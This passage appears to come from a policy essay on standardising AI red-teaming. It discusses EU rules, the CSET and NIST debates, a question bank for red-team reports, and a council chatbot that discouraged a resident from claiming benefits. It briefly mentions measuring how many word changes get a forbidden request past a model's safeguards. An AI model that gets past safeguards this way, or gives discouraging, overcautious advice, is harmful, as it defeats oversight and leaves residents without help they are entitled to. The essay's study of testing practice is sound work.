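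The European rules have the same narrow focus. Article 55 requires adversarial testing of the model, and the code's safety chapter covers companies that provide models, not those that build services with them. Signatories must consider, as far as they can foresee it, the software that others may build the model into, but OpenAI could hardly be expected to foresee how a council would penalise wrong advice about rent.

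Testers with limited time have a practical reason to concentrate on the model, since fixing a fault there fixes it in every product that uses the model. CSET (2025), reporting on its workshop on AI testing, accepts this but warns that testing a language model alone won't reveal failures that come from its interactions with other services, such as a search engine.

Majumdar and colleagues haven't tried out their scheme. They concede that methods from computer security may not transfer to AI, and that the tools for tracking problems across a whole system still need developing. The scheme could also easily become a checklist itself, because it has seven stages, each with its own set of questions.

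### The case for a standard

The experts at CSET's workshop, who came from universities, government and industry, acknowledged that AI red-teaming had no best practices. As a result, nobody can say with much confidence that one system was red-teamed better than another. A company can write "we red-teamed our model" whether two engineers spent an afternoon on it or specialists spent six months. This is unfair to companies that pay for the longer work, and it gives others a reason to do less.

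CSET suggests some ways to make exercises comparable. A team testing a model's safeguards could always test a version without them too, to see how much difference they make. It could also measure *edit distance*, the number of small changes needed to turn one text into another. If changing three words of a forbidden request gets it past the old version's safeguards, but getting past the new version's takes forty, the safeguards have probably improved. Such measures suit attacks on known rules, but they wouldn't help with Maria's question, which worked against her without any changes.

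A more promising suggestion is to define what the model may do instead of listing what it mustn't. The council could decide that its chatbot may only explain the rules, link to forms and pass people to an adviser. A tester who saw it tell Maria to apply only if she was confident would then have a finding, because the chatbot had given advice, even if nobody had thought of discouragement beforehand. However, testers would argue about where explanation ends and advice begins, and the chatbot would be less helpful to residents who want advice.

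Companies and campaigners want different standards for red-teaming. After President Biden's order, NIST asked for public comments on AI red-teaming. IAPS (2024), a think tank, asked NIST to define and distinguish different types, since practitioners were using one word for many techniques. Feffer and colleagues read the comments and found that Google had similarly complained that the word is "often used as a catch-all".

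The disagreement was mostly about the role of outsiders. Google wanted external red-teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible", but didn't explain how to judge feasibility. It also thought companies needn't publish many of the flaws found. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wanted independent testing and tools to support it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, wanted red-teamers who represent the people expected to use the system, which would have been more likely to help Maria than any definition of "red-teaming".

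Even a crude red-teaming requirement makes someone look for flaws. How much it helps depends on how it affects the companies that were already looking. Suppose 100 companies each have a product with one serious flaw. Thirty would hire a good red team anyway, each with a 50% chance of finding the flaw, so together they find 15. A new rule then makes the other 70 run a cursory exercise with a 10% chance of success, which finds seven more. If the first 30 keep their good red teams, the total rises from 15 to 22.

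But if the thirty careful companies decide that a cursory exercise is now enough, together they find only three flaws, and the total falls to ten. All 100 companies can still claim to have red-teamed. A requirement is therefore most useful where few companies would red-team without one, and where the regulator can tell a cursory exercise from a good one. The NRC is well placed to tell the difference because it runs the mock attacks on American nuclear plants itself.

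### Fixing the report and leaving the search open

One way to keep both the freedom and the comparison is to standardise what a red team must report, and let it search however it likes. Feffer and colleagues offer a bank of questions for this purpose, in three groups:

- *Before the exercise:* Which version of the model will the team test, and with which safeguards? What is the threat model? Why does this weakness take priority over others, and how much risk is acceptable? Who is on the team, and what might these people fail to notice?
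- *During it:* What instructions, time, computing power and access do the testers have? Do their resources match those of a real adversary? Which automated tools do they use, and why?
- *Afterwards:* What did the exercise cost, and did it succeed by the criteria set beforehand? Who will see the report? Who is responsible for the repairs, and how will anyone check that they worked?

The developer could answer all of these questions about its two engineers. They had an afternoon, no particular threat model and no knowledge of benefits, and they tried to make the chatbot swear. The bank wouldn't have prevented this exercise, but the council would have seen at once that it was worth little.

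The first group is the weak point. A team that must name its target and its measure of success in advance will find it easier to propose a search for something already on the list. Feffer and colleagues do allow an exercise to aim to identify "a broad range of potential vulnerabilities". It would be safer to let a team answer "we don't know yet" for part of its time, and then require it to report anything it found that it hadn't planned to look for. Elsewhere, they recommend that reports name any significant risks the team knowingly left untested. This would help readers more than most of the other answers, because they would know where a clean result has no value.

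The European code already has a requirement similar to the question bank. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report on how it ran and scored its evaluations, what access and resources the testers had, and what it assumed about how people would use the model. Reporting those assumptions could expose one such as "a cautious answer does no harm", if the company realises that it has made it.

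The report must also include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can read some of the evidence. If a failure is as common as the discouragement in the council's tests (43%), five samples have a 94% chance of including an example. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance is about 5%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and signatories must add any transcript that was important to their understanding of a risk, but officials still depend on the company to recognise what is important when failures are rare or subtle.

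Even a well-designed report can become a form to fill in. METR (2025) has published a public-domain template, with example language and placeholder sections, for the safety frameworks that companies write under the code. A small company will find this useful, though METR cautions that the template doesn't necessarily represent its own idea of a good framework. One line in a later version reads "Integrates open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviors and properties". A company can copy that line without planning to do any such testing.

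Feffer and colleagues present their questions as the start of a conversation and leave evaluating them for later. The experiments with planted flaws suggest a fairly cheap way to do that evaluation. Several teams of varying quality could search the same chatbot for planted flaws, and half of them could write their reports using the question bank. Readers who didn't know the results would then guess from each report how many flaws the team had found. If the question bank didn't make their guesses more accurate, regulators would have little reason to require it.
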